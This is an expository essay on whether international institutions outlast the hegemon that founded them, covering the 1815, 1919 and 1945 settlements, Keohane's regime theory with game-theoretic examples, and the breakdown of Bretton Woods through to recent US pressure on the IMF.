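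The League opened in January 1920 without the United States. It settled some disputes between smaller states, including Finland and Sweden's over the Åland Islands in 1921, and it got Greek troops out of Bulgaria in 1925. Larger states defied it in the 1930s. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and left the League after the Assembly condemned the conquest. Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and the League's economic sanctions left out oil, partly because members feared that American companies would supply it.

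The League of Nations lasted until 1946, but its central rule had stopped restraining great powers about ten years earlier. The Concert of Europe was almost the reverse, since its rules outlived its regular meetings.

America's absence from the League was only part of the reason the 1919 settlement failed. Slantchev argues that the Treaty of Versailles neither satisfied Germany nor deterred it from acting on its grievances. Britain and France were also reluctant to use force over Manchuria or Ethiopia. American membership might have strengthened the League's sanctions, but under Lodge's reservation the United States could still have stayed out of any war.

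### 1945: deeper commitments, made slowly

The United States had a much larger lead in 1945 than in 1919, and a large lead is one of the two conditions that Ikenberry expects to favour a bargain. But Roberts stresses that the United States had no answer to the Red Army's control of Eastern Europe. Ikenberry argues, as the military historian Alex Roland explains in a review of his book, that Washington built one order to contain the communist bloc and another to tie together the United States, Western Europe and Japan. The institutional bargain applies mainly to the second.

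American officials also had recent failures to learn from. Jervis notes that many Americans blamed the Depression and the economic rivalries of the 1930s for the rise of Hitler, so they saw economic cooperation as a way to prevent war. The Senate had changed too, and approved the United Nations Charter in July 1945 by 89 votes to 2.

The Charter did little to limit the United States' freedom, however, because a permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself. Lascurettes reports that President Franklin Roosevelt used the Concert of Europe as a guide in planning the Council. In the IMF and World Bank, the United States had the most votes because it was the largest contributor. These early institutions gave other states a voice and committed the United States to common procedures, but they left it well protected from being outvoted on the issues that mattered most to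 it.

Washington was slower to commit money and troops. It cut off wartime Lend-Lease aid within days of Japan's surrender, and by mid-1947 it had reduced its armed forces from about 12 million to 1.6 million. European governments then pressed it to stay. Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence pact in March 1948, partly to show that they would contribute to their own defence if the United States joined them. NATO followed in April 1949.

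Even then, NATO's treaty did not oblige the United States to go to war. Article 5 requires each member to help an ally under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which leaves almost as much discretion as Lodge had demanded 30 years before. The greater difference was the American troops in Europe, who probably did more than the treaty's wording to make the promise believable. In 1951, after war had broken out in Korea, the United States began sending four more divisions to Europe. A Soviet attack would now have killed American soldiers at once, which made it much harder for Washington to stand aside.

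The United Nations, the IMF, the World Bank and NATO all still exist more than 75 years after their founding. Their rules have survived less consistently, since members have rewritten some and broken others.

### How much did the Soviet threat explain?

A simpler explanation for the settlement of 1945 is that its members feared the Soviet Union. Glaser criticizes writers on the liberal order for focusing on relations among its members and neglecting its relations with states outside. Writers who leave out the Soviet threat could easily credit institutions with cooperation that came from fear.

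Judging by the order of events, the Soviet threat explains the deepest American commitments well but the first postwar institutions poorly. Soviet representatives attended the 1944 conference that designed the IMF and World Bank, and the Soviet Union received a veto in the United Nations. Washington could not have created these bodies to contain a country that it expected to join them. By the time it made its deepest commitments, the United States saw the Soviet Union as a serious danger. It offered Marshall Plan aid in 1947, joined NATO in 1949 and reinforced its troops in 1951.

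Ikenberry concedes that the Cold War reinforced cooperation, which makes it hard to judge how much the institutions contributed during those years. He therefore gives special weight to what happened afterwards. Many realists expected NATO to weaken and old rivalries to return once the Soviet threat had gone, but relations among the Western democracies stayed close and some institutions grew. He also argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made German power less alarming. That claim is hard to test, because the Soviet Union was losing its allies and its economy was failing, so it might have agreed anyway.

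The survival of Western institutions after 1991 is better evidence. It shows that they did not need a common enemy to survive. But it does not show that they could do without a hegemon, because the Soviet collapse left the United States more dominant than before.

The Soviet Union also used institutions extensively to tie its allies together, as Nau noted in the exchange of letters by Jervis and colleagues. Those allies began to leave as soon as they no longer feared Soviet force, and the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991. This supports Ikenberry's view that consent matters, but it fits equally well with the realist view that institutions depend on their founder's power.

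### What three cases can show

| Settlement | Leader's advantage | Democracies | Shared threat | Leader's commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1815 | Britain at sea, Russia on land | None by modern standards | France | 20-year alliance and regular meetings |
| 1919 | United States in wealth, less so in arms | Most of the main allies | Germany, defeated and largely disarmed | None ratified |
| 1945–51 | United States in most things outside the Soviet sphere | Most of the Western states | Soviet Union, increasingly from 1947 | Economic institutions, alliance, aid and troops |

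The 1945 settlement combined the largest power gap between the leader and other states, many democracies and, before long, the strongest shared threat. Three cases are too few to show which of these mattered most. The leader's commitment varied with the shared threat at least as closely as with Ikenberry's two conditions. The Americans faced the weakest threat in 1919, when they committed least, and the strongest after 1947, when they committed most.

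Using these settlements to test the argument is also circular, because Ikenberry drew his pattern from them and then used them to illustrate it. A theory made this way will usually fit its cases, especially if the author can attribute a poor fit to bad luck or bad leadership, as he does for 1919. He is open about some of this, calling his model an "ideal type" to which no settlement fully conforms. Jervis's theory that concerts form only after a great war against a would-be hegemon has the same weakness. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, points out that Jervis took his definition of a concert directly from the nineteenth-century example.

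Roberts asks why Ikenberry left out the congresses of 1856 and 1878, where the European powers negotiated over the declining Ottoman Empire. The three cases Ikenberry chose are also not independent of one another. According to Lascurettes, Wilson meant the League to be the opposite of the Vienna system, and Roosevelt returned to the Concert of Europe as a model after the League had failed. The growth of institutions from one settlement to the next may therefore partly reflect statesmen learning from their predecessors, regardless of the balance of power or the number of democracies.

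The cases are useful mainly for ruling out strong claims. The Concert shows that restraint among great powers can last for decades without democracy or a permanent organisation. The American refusal in 1919 shows that a leading democracy with willing partners may still reject the bargain. Neither case shows what happens to a regime as its founder slowly declines, because Britain left the congresses while its industrial lead was still growing and the United States never joined the League. Only the 1945 settlement has been through a long relative decline of its main founder.

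## Why might rules survive when the power behind them fades?

By the early 1970s, American scholars saw their country's relative decline and began to ask what would happen to the economic institutions it had founded. Several expected those institutions to weaken too, reasoning that an open, stable world economy needs one dominant state to maintain it and becomes more closed and less stable as that state loses its lead. The political scientist Robert Keohane named this idea hegemonic stability theory in 1980, though he did not accept it. His *After Hegemony* (1984) is the best-known explanation of why rules might last anyway.

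### One stabiliser

Kindleberger, who had worked on the Marshall Plan, concluded from the Depression that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". As *A Really Big Question* recounts, he thought that some country had to keep its market open to other countries' goods, lend abroad through slumps, and supply emergency credit in a crisis. The resulting stability is what economists call a public good: all countries gain from it, including those that contribute nothing, and one country's gain takes nothing from another's. Small and medium-sized countries are tempted to leave the cost to others, so the world may go without this stability unless one country is big enough to find it worth paying for alone.

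Krasner and another political scientist, Robert Gilpin, thought that the dominant state acted more for its own benefit. *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (Krasner 1976) applies this view to trade. A large, advanced economy depends less on foreign trade than a small one does, and it can move workers and capital into new industries more easily. Because it would lose less if trade stopped, it can threaten to close its market when it wants something, so open trade gives it leverage as well as income. Gilpin added that rising states try to rewrite rules made for the old leader, and keep trying as long as they expect the gains to exceed the losses.

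Krasner checked his argument against 150 years of trade, using tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how much trade stayed inside regional blocs.

| Period | Leading economy | Trade | Fits the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–79 | Britain, rising | More open | Yes |
| 1879–1900 | Britain, starting to slip | Somewhat more closed | Yes |
| 1900–13 | Britain, declining | More open | No |
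| 1919–39 | United States, strongest but not leading | More closed | No |
| 1945–60 | United States, dominant | More open | Yes |
| 1960 to the mid-1970s | United States, declining | No clear turn to closure | No |

The misfit between the wars may not count heavily against the theory, because the American share of world trade was then only 26 per cent larger than its nearest rival's, whereas Britain's had been about double in the late nineteenth century. In the other two misfits, however, the leader declined and trade stayed open. Krasner attributed this to domestic politics. Earlier policies had strengthened groups with a stake in openness, and those groups kept the government from changing course when its international position changed. One of the theory's founders had therefore described a way for rules to outlast the power behind them.

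### What selfish governments get from a regime

Keohane accepted the realists' picture of governments as selfish and calculating. He argued that such governments would still want regimes, because without regimes they fail to make agreements that would benefit everyone.

To show how this happens, he borrowed the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are defective and buyers do not, so buyers offer less for all of them. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so some sales that would have suited both sides never take place. A government considering an agreement has the same worry as the buyers, because its partner knows more than it does about whether the partner means to comply.

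Keohane took a second argument from the economist Ronald Coase. In one example, soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its washing indoors. Even if the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, and both are better off without any help from a court. Some economists concluded that states could settle their disputes in the same way. Keohane replied that Coase's result requires clear legal rights, full information and free bargaining, none of which exists between states. He treated regimes as partial substitutes for these missing conditions.

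Regimes provide information by setting standards against which members can judge one another, and their secretariats supply data to all members on roughly equal terms. Officials who meet regularly also learn what their counterparts are likely to do. Keohane thought governments with open decision-making had an advantage here, because their partners can see how much support an agreement has.

Regimes also make bargaining easier. Members settle the general rules once and can apply them to each new dispute, so each additional issue takes less effort to negotiate. When the same negotiators handle several issues, a government can give way on one in return for something on another. But regimes make some deals riskier, because a country that discriminates against a trading partner violates a general rule and invites retaliation.

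Linking issues gives governments a reason to obey rules that hurt them in a particular case. In Keohane's example, makers of nuts and bolts press their government for import quotas. If nuts and bolts were the only issue, the government might agree. But it also wants other countries to open their markets to its semiconductors, and breaking the rule against quotas would make this harder.

Formal retaliation is unreliable. The GATT, the postwar trade agreement, allowed members to retaliate against a country that broke its rules, but by 1984 they had done so only once, and ineffectively. If a violation hurts many countries slightly, none has much reason to take on the burden of punishing it. Keohane therefore gave more weight to reputation. A government that breaks the rules shares the damage to the system with everyone else, but it alone suffers the damage to its reputation, which makes later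 agreements harder to get. Reputation only deters violations if other governments are watching and expect to deal with the violator again.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to work out when selfish players will keep an agreement. Suppose that two states have each promised to keep tariffs low. In each round:

- *T* = 5 is what a state gets by cheating while the other complies (the temptation).
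- *R* = 3 is what each gets if both comply (the reward).
- *P* = 1 is what each gets if both cheat (the punishment).
- *S* = 0 is what a state gets by complying while the other cheats (the sucker's payoff).

If two players play only once, each does better by cheating, because cheating earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. They end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

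This changes if they expect to keep playing. Suppose that each complies until the other cheats, and then never complies again. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value now of one unit received in the next round, like *d* in the two-period example. Complying for ever is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Cheating brings *T* once and *P* in every round after that, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

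δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With these numbers, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A government that values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's should keep the agreement, even without a hegemon to enforce it.

Permanent punishment is a severe assumption. Under "tit for tat", the strategy that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous, a state copies the other's last move. A state that cheats once and then complies again suffers only one bad round, so states must be more patient for the threat to deter them, and the threshold rises to 0.67.

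The value of δ also depends on whether a state expects the regime to last. If a government's δ is 0.8 but it thinks there is an even chance that the regime will be gone next year whatever it does, it should act as if its δ were 0.4, and cheat. If a hegemon's decline leads members to expect the regime to collapse soon, that expectation alone could therefore destroy it.

Monitoring matters because the condition above holds only if partners notice cheating at once. If they take two years to notice, a cheating government collects 5 twice, and compliance requires δ² to be at least 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.71. If they take four years, δ must be at least about 0.84. Good reporting can therefore keep relatively impatient governments compliant, and members can pay for it together when the hegemon no longer does the monitoring.

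The same arithmetic shows when linking issues helps. If cheating on a second issue brought only 3.5 and the other payoffs were unchanged, that issue's own threshold would be 0.2. A government with a δ of 0.4 would then comply on the second issue but cheat on the first. If cheating on either ended cooperation on both, the combined threshold would be (8.5 − 6)/(8.5 − 2), or about 0.38, and the government would comply on both. Linking two identical issues would achieve nothing, because a government could cheat on both at once.

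### Cheaper to keep than to build

The difficulties that make regimes useful also make them hard to create. Keohane wrote that if regimes took no effort to build, there would be little point in having them, since governments could make a new agreement whenever a problem arose. Once a regime exists, its founders have already done the work of creating it, and members weigh only its future benefits against the burden of maintaining it.

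Suppose a regime costs 100 to set up and then brings its members 12 a year after expenses. Members who want their money back within ten years will build it. If the founder then declines and the yearly gain falls to 5, the regime would no longer be worth building, because it would return only 50 in ten years. The members should still keep it, because 5 a year is better than nothing. A better-designed replacement that brought in 8 a year would not be worth another 100, because it would add only 3 a year. The members could therefore keep the rules for decades, even though none of them would choose those rules today.

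To explain why regimes might outlast a hegemon, Keohane drew on the economist Oliver Williamson's work on groups of large firms. In Williamson's model, cooperation tends to settle at either a high or a low level, and raising it from low to high takes much better conditions than keeping it high. If international regimes behave the same way, a regime may survive the loss of the hegemon that made it possible. The political scientist Celeste Wallander later refined this argument in the case of NATO by asking which of an institution's assets can serve a new purpose.

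Keohane expected a "quite long" lag between the decline of American hegemony and the disruption of its regimes, so a regime that eventually weakened would not refute him. He also did not claim that such regimes are good for the world. Some exist to impose costs on outsiders, as cartels do.

### A few states in place of one

A few states can jointly maintain a public good after the leader that paid for it declines, although Kindleberger thought that only a single state could supply stability. Suppose the good costs 100 a year and is worth 300 to all states together. A leader that receives 40 per cent of the benefit gets 120, so it can pay the whole cost and still gain 20. If its share drops to 25 per cent, it gets only 75 and will no longer pay the whole cost. But if two other states receive 20 and 15 per cent, the three get 180 between them. They can split the cost in proportion to their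 benefits, paying about 42, 33 and 25, and all three gain.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one and argued that both depend on assumptions about public goods and collective action that may not hold. If several states can act together, hegemonic stability is only "a special case" (quoted in *A Really Big Question*). Keohane made much the same argument, noting that a handful of rich countries did most of the important economic bargaining of his time and that each could watch and respond to the others.

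Members of a small group may still try to free-ride. In the example, any two of the three states together receive more than 100, so each has a reason to hold back and hope that the other two will pay. They need to make each payment conditional on the others, which is easier if a regime records who has paid. It also helps if they can exclude countries that do not pay. Keohane cites Snidal's earlier observation that the benefits of regimes are rarely pure public goods. For example, only members can borrow from the IMF, and GATT members could deny their tariff cuts to countries that refused the rules.

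The number of states sharing the benefit also matters. If the same 60 per cent went to thirty states with 2 per cent each, each would receive 6 and owe about 3.3. Each would still gain by paying, but the others might hardly notice if one stopped. A founder's decline is therefore less dangerous to a regime when it leaves three or four large powers than when it spreads power among many states.

### Trade, money and oil

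Keohane compared changes in the United States' resources with changes in the regimes for trade, money and oil to see how far American decline explained what had happened since the mid-1960s. Decline explained the most in oil, less in money and the least in trade. The United States ended the fixed link between the dollar and gold in 1971, but the IMF survived.

In trade, the pressure for protection came largely from industries losing sales to imports, and it would have existed even without American decline. Textiles and steel got new barriers, but rich countries' exports fell in volume only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83, and grew faster than their economies in every other year.

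The United States often protected its industries by persuading exporters to limit their own sales through "voluntary" restraints when it could have imposed import quotas. Quotas would have been simpler and would have left more of the profit in the importing country. But voluntary restraints evaded the purpose of the GATT without directly breaking its explicit prohibitions, and they often had loopholes that let imports keep growing. Governments would hardly have accepted these disadvantages to stay within the letter of the rules if the rules had no force.

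In *Hegemonic stability theory*, Webb and Krasner (1989) test the theory more broadly. The American share of output in the OECD, the organisation of rich market economies, fell from 58 per cent in 1953 to 40 per cent in 1970 and then stayed about the same. Tariffs kept falling, and negotiators agreed further cuts in the late 1970s, well after American relative power had peaked. World trade grew 1.45 times as fast as output in the 1960s and 1.38 times as fast between 1980 and 1987. International bank lending rose from $12 billion in 1964 to $1,485 billion in 1985.

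Between 1980 and 1983, however, the share of manufactured imports facing non-tariff barriers rose from 6 to 13 per cent in the United States and from 11 to 15 per cent in the European Community. There were no comparable figures for the 1950s, so nobody could tell whether these barriers had fully replaced the old tariffs. Webb and Krasner still concluded that, if the United States was no longer a hegemon, the world economy had "performed too well, and remained too open" for the strong version of the theory to hold. They were unsure whether American hegemony had ended.

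A longer comparison also went against the strong version of hegemonic stability theory. Eichengreen's *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* examined how the classical gold standard, the interwar gold standard and Bretton Woods were created, operated and collapsed. According to *A Really Big Question*, he found evidence for and against the theory, and a dominant state seemed neither necessary nor sufficient to explain their rise and fall.

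Oil is the strongest case for the theory. Arab exporters tried to cut supplies after the 1967 war with Israel, but failed because the United States had spare production that could make up for the loss. By 1973 it had none, and their embargo worked. *Oil and Order* (2021) calls the change a "partial decline" in American hegemony. A state can lose control of one area while it keeps others. Gottlieb, in *Post-Hegemonic Regimes and the Prospects for International Cooperation*, used the case against Keohane. He traced the Western oil regime from its creation under American dominance to its end after that dominance was lost, and argued that Western attempts to rebuild it had failed.

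The main attempt was the International Energy Agency (IEA), which the United States and other oil-importing countries founded in 1974. Members promised to share oil in an emergency. Keohane saw the agency as evidence that a severe crisis could lead states to create a regime without a hegemon. But it did little in its first real test. After the Iranian revolution in 1979, European and Japanese buyers bid frantically against one another and drove prices up, although overall supplies were adequate. As *Political Economy of World Energy* recounts, members did not invoke the sharing scheme. The scheme addressed physical shortages, but most of the damage came from panic over prices.

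American government auditors also doubted that the scheme would work. GAO's *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency* found errors in the scheme's data, a misleading account of members' emergency stocks and no complete procedure for settling price disputes. These are weaknesses in information and bargaining, both of which Keohane thought regimes could improve. The failure therefore counts against the IEA's design at least as much as against his theory.

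Haggard and Simmons doubted that an oil regime ever existed before 1970. If they were right, the events of 1973 show what happens when power fades and few agreed rules exist to take its place. The trade regime, which had detailed rules, regular negotiations and a staff, held up much better. But American power had also fallen further in oil than in trade, so these two cases cannot prove that the rules made the difference.

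### Do regimes only reflect power?

Realists often treat regimes as a by-product of power, whose rules change when strong states want them to. Keohane accepted much of this. Like Gruber later, he saw that powerful states can narrow others' choices before bargaining starts. During and just after the Second World War, for example, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and tightened its grip on Middle Eastern oil, so Britain had more to lose by resisting American plans. Keohane disagreed with realists about what happens once the rules are in place and the balance of power has shifted.

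The survival of the postwar institutions does not settle this by itself. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* observes that both camps cite the continued strength of the IMF and the liberal trade system as evidence. Hegemony theorists say the United States was still sustaining the system, while institutionalists say the system was sustaining itself. Time lags make the dispute harder to resolve. Defenders of hegemonic stability can say that collapse is still to come, and Keohane also expected a delay. Webb and Krasner admitted that nobody had worked out how long the lag should be. Without such an estimate, almost any date of collapse would fit both theories.

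Keohane's later judgement weakens his historical evidence. In his 2016 retrospective, he recalled arguing in 1984 that the United States had already lost its hegemonic position, and that "egoism" would make it less willing to invest in leadership. But by 2016 he had conceded the point about lost hegemony to Strange. If she was right, the trade regime of the 1970s and 1980s survived under a weaker hegemon, which was a milder test than his title implied. That would undermine his claim that regimes had already outlived American hegemony, but not his account of why they are useful.

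### Gains relative to rivals

In most of Keohane's argument, governments consider only whether an agreement leaves them better off. *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), a well-known realist critique, objects that governments also consider whether a rival would gain more, since the rival might turn its extra wealth into military power.

A simple way to express this is to take a state's own payoff and subtract *k* times the amount by which its rival's payoff is larger, where *k* measures how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose a deal gives the state 3 and its rival 5, and each would get 1 without a deal. The deal is worth 3 − 2*k* to the state, so it will refuse if *k* is more than 1, even though signing would triple its own payoff.

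Equal deals also become harder to keep. In the repeated game above, a cheat gets 5 while its victim gets 0, and a state that cares about its relative position also values that gap in its favour. The patience needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.6 if *k* is 0.2, and to 0.78 if *k* is 1. Rivals can still cooperate, but they need more patience or better monitoring.

Webb and Krasner thought that *After Hegemony* had neglected security. The countries that opened their economies to one another after 1945 were all on the American side in the Cold War. They had little reason to fear one another's armies, and if Japan or West Germany grew richer, the alliance against the Soviet Union grew stronger. The United States even tolerated Japanese import restrictions and the European common market to keep those countries on its side. The Soviet bloc stayed largely outside. The trade regime's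 good record therefore comes from a period when the countries catching up with its founder were allies. The trade figures from the 1970s and 1980s can't show whether such a regime would hold if the country catching up were a military rival.

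## What survived when the Bretton Woods money system broke down?

Governments often evaded the postwar trade rules but seldom rejected them outright. In monetary affairs, however, the United States openly abandoned a commitment that limited its own conduct, and other governments soon gave up the rest of the exchange-rate system. Yet the IMF, founded to run that system, still has 191 members.

### The 1944 design

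Delegates from 44 countries agreed on the new system at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. Bordo (2017), in *The Operation and Demise of the Bretton Woods System*, describes it as a compromise between an American plan by Harry Dexter White and a British one by John Maynard Keynes. Both men wanted to avoid a repeat of the 1930s, when countries devalued their currencies to gain an advantage in trade.

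Exchange rates were fixed but adjustable. Each member declared a par value for its currency, in gold or dollars, and agreed to keep market rates within 1 per cent of it. A member could change its par value to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the IMF's Articles of Agreement did not define. Governments could also control capital flows, which made it harder for speculators to force a change.

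Most other countries kept their currencies steady against the dollar, while the United States met its obligations by selling gold to foreign governments and central banks at $35 an ounce. The United States thereby bound itself, because if it put too many dollars into the world, those governments and banks could exchange them for its gold.

The IMF lent to its members and oversaw their exchange rates. Members paid quotas, or subscriptions, into a common pool, and a country short of foreign currency could borrow from it instead of devaluing or blocking imports. The Fund also had to approve any large change in a currency's par value, but its oversight was never strong. Britain gave it about a day's notice before devaluing by 30 per cent in 1949, and Canada let its currency float from 1950 to 1962, although the Fund's Articles of Agreement did not allow it.

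### Triffin's dilemma

In 1960 the economist Robert Triffin argued that the system would undermine itself. As trade grew, countries needed larger reserves to defend their exchange rates. Mines did not produce enough gold for this, so most of the new reserves had to be dollars, which the United States supplied by paying out more abroad than it took in. But every dollar held by a foreign central bank was a claim on American gold. If the United States stopped running deficits, the world would run short of reserves, but if it continued, the claims would outgrow the gold and their holders would begin to doubt that it could redeem them at $35 an ounce.

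At first, most central banks preferred dollars, which earned interest and were cheaper to trade than gold. According to American Foreign Relations' *International Monetary Fund and World Bank*, they began to buy more American gold after the main West European currencies became convertible at the end of 1958. According to VoxEU's *The operation and demise of the Bretton Woods system*, by 1959 the American gold stock only equalled total dollar liabilities to foreigners, and by 1964 it was smaller than the dollars held by foreign monetary authorities alone. In August 1971 the United States had about $10 billion in gold, and the official claims were at least three times as large.

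Economists disagree about how dangerous this was. Garber writes that it is "not clear" why the accumulation of dollar claims was a problem. A sound bank also owes its depositors far more than it keeps in cash. The danger is a run. Suppose that four central banks each hold $10, and the United States has $10 worth of gold. The system can continue if all four keep their dollars, but if one demands gold, it gets paid in full and leaves nothing for the others. A central bank that expects a run therefore has reason to demand gold first.

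Triffin's argument makes it harder to blame the collapse on American decline. The pressure came partly from the growth of trade, which the system's founders had wanted, and it would have built up even if the American share of world output had stayed the same. Decline still mattered, because as Europe and Japan grew richer, they accumulated more dollars and became harder to persuade.

### From the gold pool to floating rates

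In 1961 the United States and seven European countries set up the gold pool. Their central banks jointly sold gold in London whenever private buying threatened to push the price well above the official $35 an ounce, because a central bank could otherwise have bought gold from Washington at $35 and resold it at a profit. The United States supplied half of the gold. The pool worked while buying was moderate, but France stopped contributing in 1967, and the devaluation of sterling that November set off a rush for gold. The members lost roughly $3 billion of gold before they closed the pool in March 1968. After that, central banks traded gold with one another at $35 while the private price moved freely.

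Washington also discouraged its allies from using their right to exchange dollars for gold. In 1967, during talks about the cost of keeping American troops in West Germany, the head of the West German central bank promised in writing that the bank would not convert its dollars. West Germany, which relied on American protection, gave up its means of enforcing the American promise to pay in gold.

In 1969, IMF members tried to solve Triffin's dilemma by agreeing to create special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the Fund could issue, but the first issues were small compared with the flow of dollars. Meanwhile, American inflation had risen with spending on the Vietnam War and social programmes. *The Operation and Demise of the Bretton Woods System* explains that this inflation spread to Europe and Japan through their trade and payments surpluses, and that in 1971 they began to convert their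 dollars into gold.

The United States was also heading for its first annual trade deficit since the nineteenth century. A cheaper dollar would have helped its exporters, but other countries set their exchange rates against the dollar, so Washington could not easily devalue without their cooperation. On 15 August 1971, without consulting the IMF, President Richard Nixon suspended the sale of gold to foreign governments and put a 10 per cent surcharge on many imports, mainly to make other countries raise the value of their currencies.

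The surcharge worked for a while. At the Smithsonian Institution in Washington that December, ten leading economies agreed to devalue the dollar by raising the official gold price to $38, revalue the yen and the German mark, and let market rates move 2.25 per cent either side of the new exchange rates. But the United States did not resume gold sales, so nothing forced it to defend the new rates. Britain floated the pound in June 1972. The United States devalued again in February 1973, and by the end of March the main European currencies and the yen were floating against the dollar.

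Floating exchange rates violated the IMF's Articles, which still required par values. Members spent the next few years trying to design a new system and then legalised what they were already doing. The amendment, agreed in 1976 and in force from April 1978, let each country choose its own exchange arrangement. A member could tie its currency to any external anchor except gold, according to the World Gold Council's *The Second Amendment to the IMF Articles*.

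### Which parts survived?

The exchange-rate rules survived less well than other parts of the Bretton Woods system. They remained formally in force until 1978, but governments had stopped obeying them in 1973, and they failed every other test of survival.

| Part of the 1944 system | What happened to it | Does it still serve its purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| The IMF | Survived and gained members | Partly |
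| Par values | Abandoned in 1973, repealed in 1978 | No |
| Dollars exchangeable for gold | Suspended in 1971, never restored | No |
| Lending to members short of foreign currency | Survived and grew | Yes, though for different crises |
| Free payments for trade | Survived, and many more members now accept it | Largely |
| Oversight of exchange rates | Became surveillance of economic policy | Weakly, for countries that do not borrow |

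The dollar also remained the main reserve currency, as the IMF's *Reserve Accumulation and International Monetary Stability* (2016) notes, even though the United States no longer promised to exchange it for gold.

The rule on free payments forbids members to restrict the payments their residents make for ordinary trade with other countries. It lasted beyond the par values because governments had their own reasons to want trade and could keep the rule without defending any particular exchange rate.

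The Fund survived by changing its work. De Vries (2016), its official historian for these years, records that it took on new activities and lent more after par values collapsed. The 1978 amendment required it to exercise "firm surveillance" over members' exchange-rate policies. In practice, its staff visit each country, usually once a year, examine the whole economy and write a report. A country that doesn't need a loan can ignore their advice.

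Countries that do need a loan have less freedom. In 1982 Mexico could no longer pay its debts to foreign banks, and other Latin American countries soon had the same trouble. The Fund's managing director would not approve a loan of nearly $4 billion to Mexico until those banks promised to lend $5 billion more. The banks all saw that new lending would protect their old loans, but each preferred to leave it to the others. The Fund got them to act together by making its own loan conditional on theirs. It later lent to Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea in the Asian crisis of 1997–98, and to Greece, Ireland and Portugal in 2010 and 2011. The textbook chapter *The Breakup of the Bretton Woods System, 1973* observes that the quota system is the same, but that many countries now borrow because they cannot pay their debts, whether or not they have a fixed exchange rate to defend.

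In August 1982 Mexico was days from default, and nobody could have negotiated a new international lender in time. The IMF's existing quotas, staff and lending procedures were therefore useful for a purpose that its founders had not planned. This is good evidence for Keohane's argument that it is easier to maintain an institution than to create one.

### Did the regime adapt, or did its founder break it?

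Optimists can treat these events as one regime adjusting to new conditions. Nixon called the suspension temporary, and Truman (2017), in *The End of the Bretton Woods International Monetary System*, writes that American officials did not intend the suspension to end the system. The United States kept negotiating inside the Fund until 1976 and then accepted amended Articles that applied to every member. West Germany had also found the old rules too rigid and had floated the mark in May 1971, three months before Nixon acted. On this view, the United States gave up a particular rule but stayed bound to a process of consultation.

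Whether the move to floating exchange rates was a change within the regime or a change of regime, in Krasner's terms, depends on which norm was central. The founders wrote several aims into the IMF's first Article, including exchange stability and the avoidance of competitive devaluation. If the central norm was stability, floating replaced the regime, but if it was that countries should not manipulate their currencies at one another's expense, members kept the norm and changed the rules that served it.

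The less flattering interpretation is that the United States broke the rule that constrained it but kept the IMF because it was useful. The right to demand gold was the only part of the system that let foreigners penalise the United States for its policies, and the United States ended it when they began to use it in earnest. The surcharge also made other governments bear much of the adjustment. Restoring a general system of par values under the new Articles requires 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block it. If this interpretation is right, self-binding lasts only while it does little harm to the founder's interests, much as Schweller and Glaser argue.

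American conduct before 1971 partly contradicts the harsher view. From 1963 the United States taxed its citizens' purchases of foreign securities, and in 1968 it put compulsory limits on its companies' investment abroad, both to slow the outflow of dollars. Without the promise to sell gold, it would have had little reason to do either. The promise therefore restrained the United States for about a decade, at some cost to American investors and companies. But the government protected the promise with controls and pressure on allies, and never accepted the recession or much tighter monetary policy that might have preserved it.

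The sceptics seem right about August 1971, and the optimists have a better account of the years that followed. The United States could have left the Fund or let it decline, but instead helped give it new work. However, the duties it accepted in 1978, which included Fund surveillance, were much looser than the duty it had dropped, which was to exchange dollars for gold. The Fund's long life is evidence that a useful organisation can outlast its original rules, but not that the founder would keep a rule that hurt its own interests.

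### American pressure in 2025 and 2026

The looser Articles also let members change the Fund's work without another amendment. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the Fund's performance, describes Articles I and IV as a "flexible legal foundation" and says that members' views of the mandate have shifted with their priorities. Climate change is the clearest example. The Bretton Woods Project (2025), which monitors the Fund and the World Bank, reports that climate became part of the Fund's surveillance in 2021 and of its lending in 2022 through a new Resilience and Sustainability Trust.

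The second Trump administration objected. Soon after taking office in January 2025, it had ordered a review of American membership in all international organisations, and Good Authority judged that withdrawal from the IMF was not "unthinkable". The Observer noted that Project 2025, a conservative plan for the new presidency, had called for withdrawal. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was milder in April, saying that the IMF and World Bank served "critical roles" but should give up their "sprawling and unfocused agendas", according to Axios' *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* (2025). The next day the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said the Fund would build his concerns into its policies. Zawya reported that she described it as a membership organisation that would do what its members wanted.

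Several changes followed. In October 2025, *Statement by Scott Bessent* (2025) welcomed the Fund's decisions to fold its climate and gender units into a unit for macro-financial and structural policies and to drop non-core subjects from its Board's programme. By April 2026 the Fund had also proposed no real growth in its administrative budget and was taking steps to sell a hotel it owned in Washington. Bessent approved of both in *Statement by Mr. Bessent* (2026). He still complained of "mission creep" but was friendlier than a year before, and Channels TV (2026) quotes him as saying that the two institutions were moving in a "constructive way".

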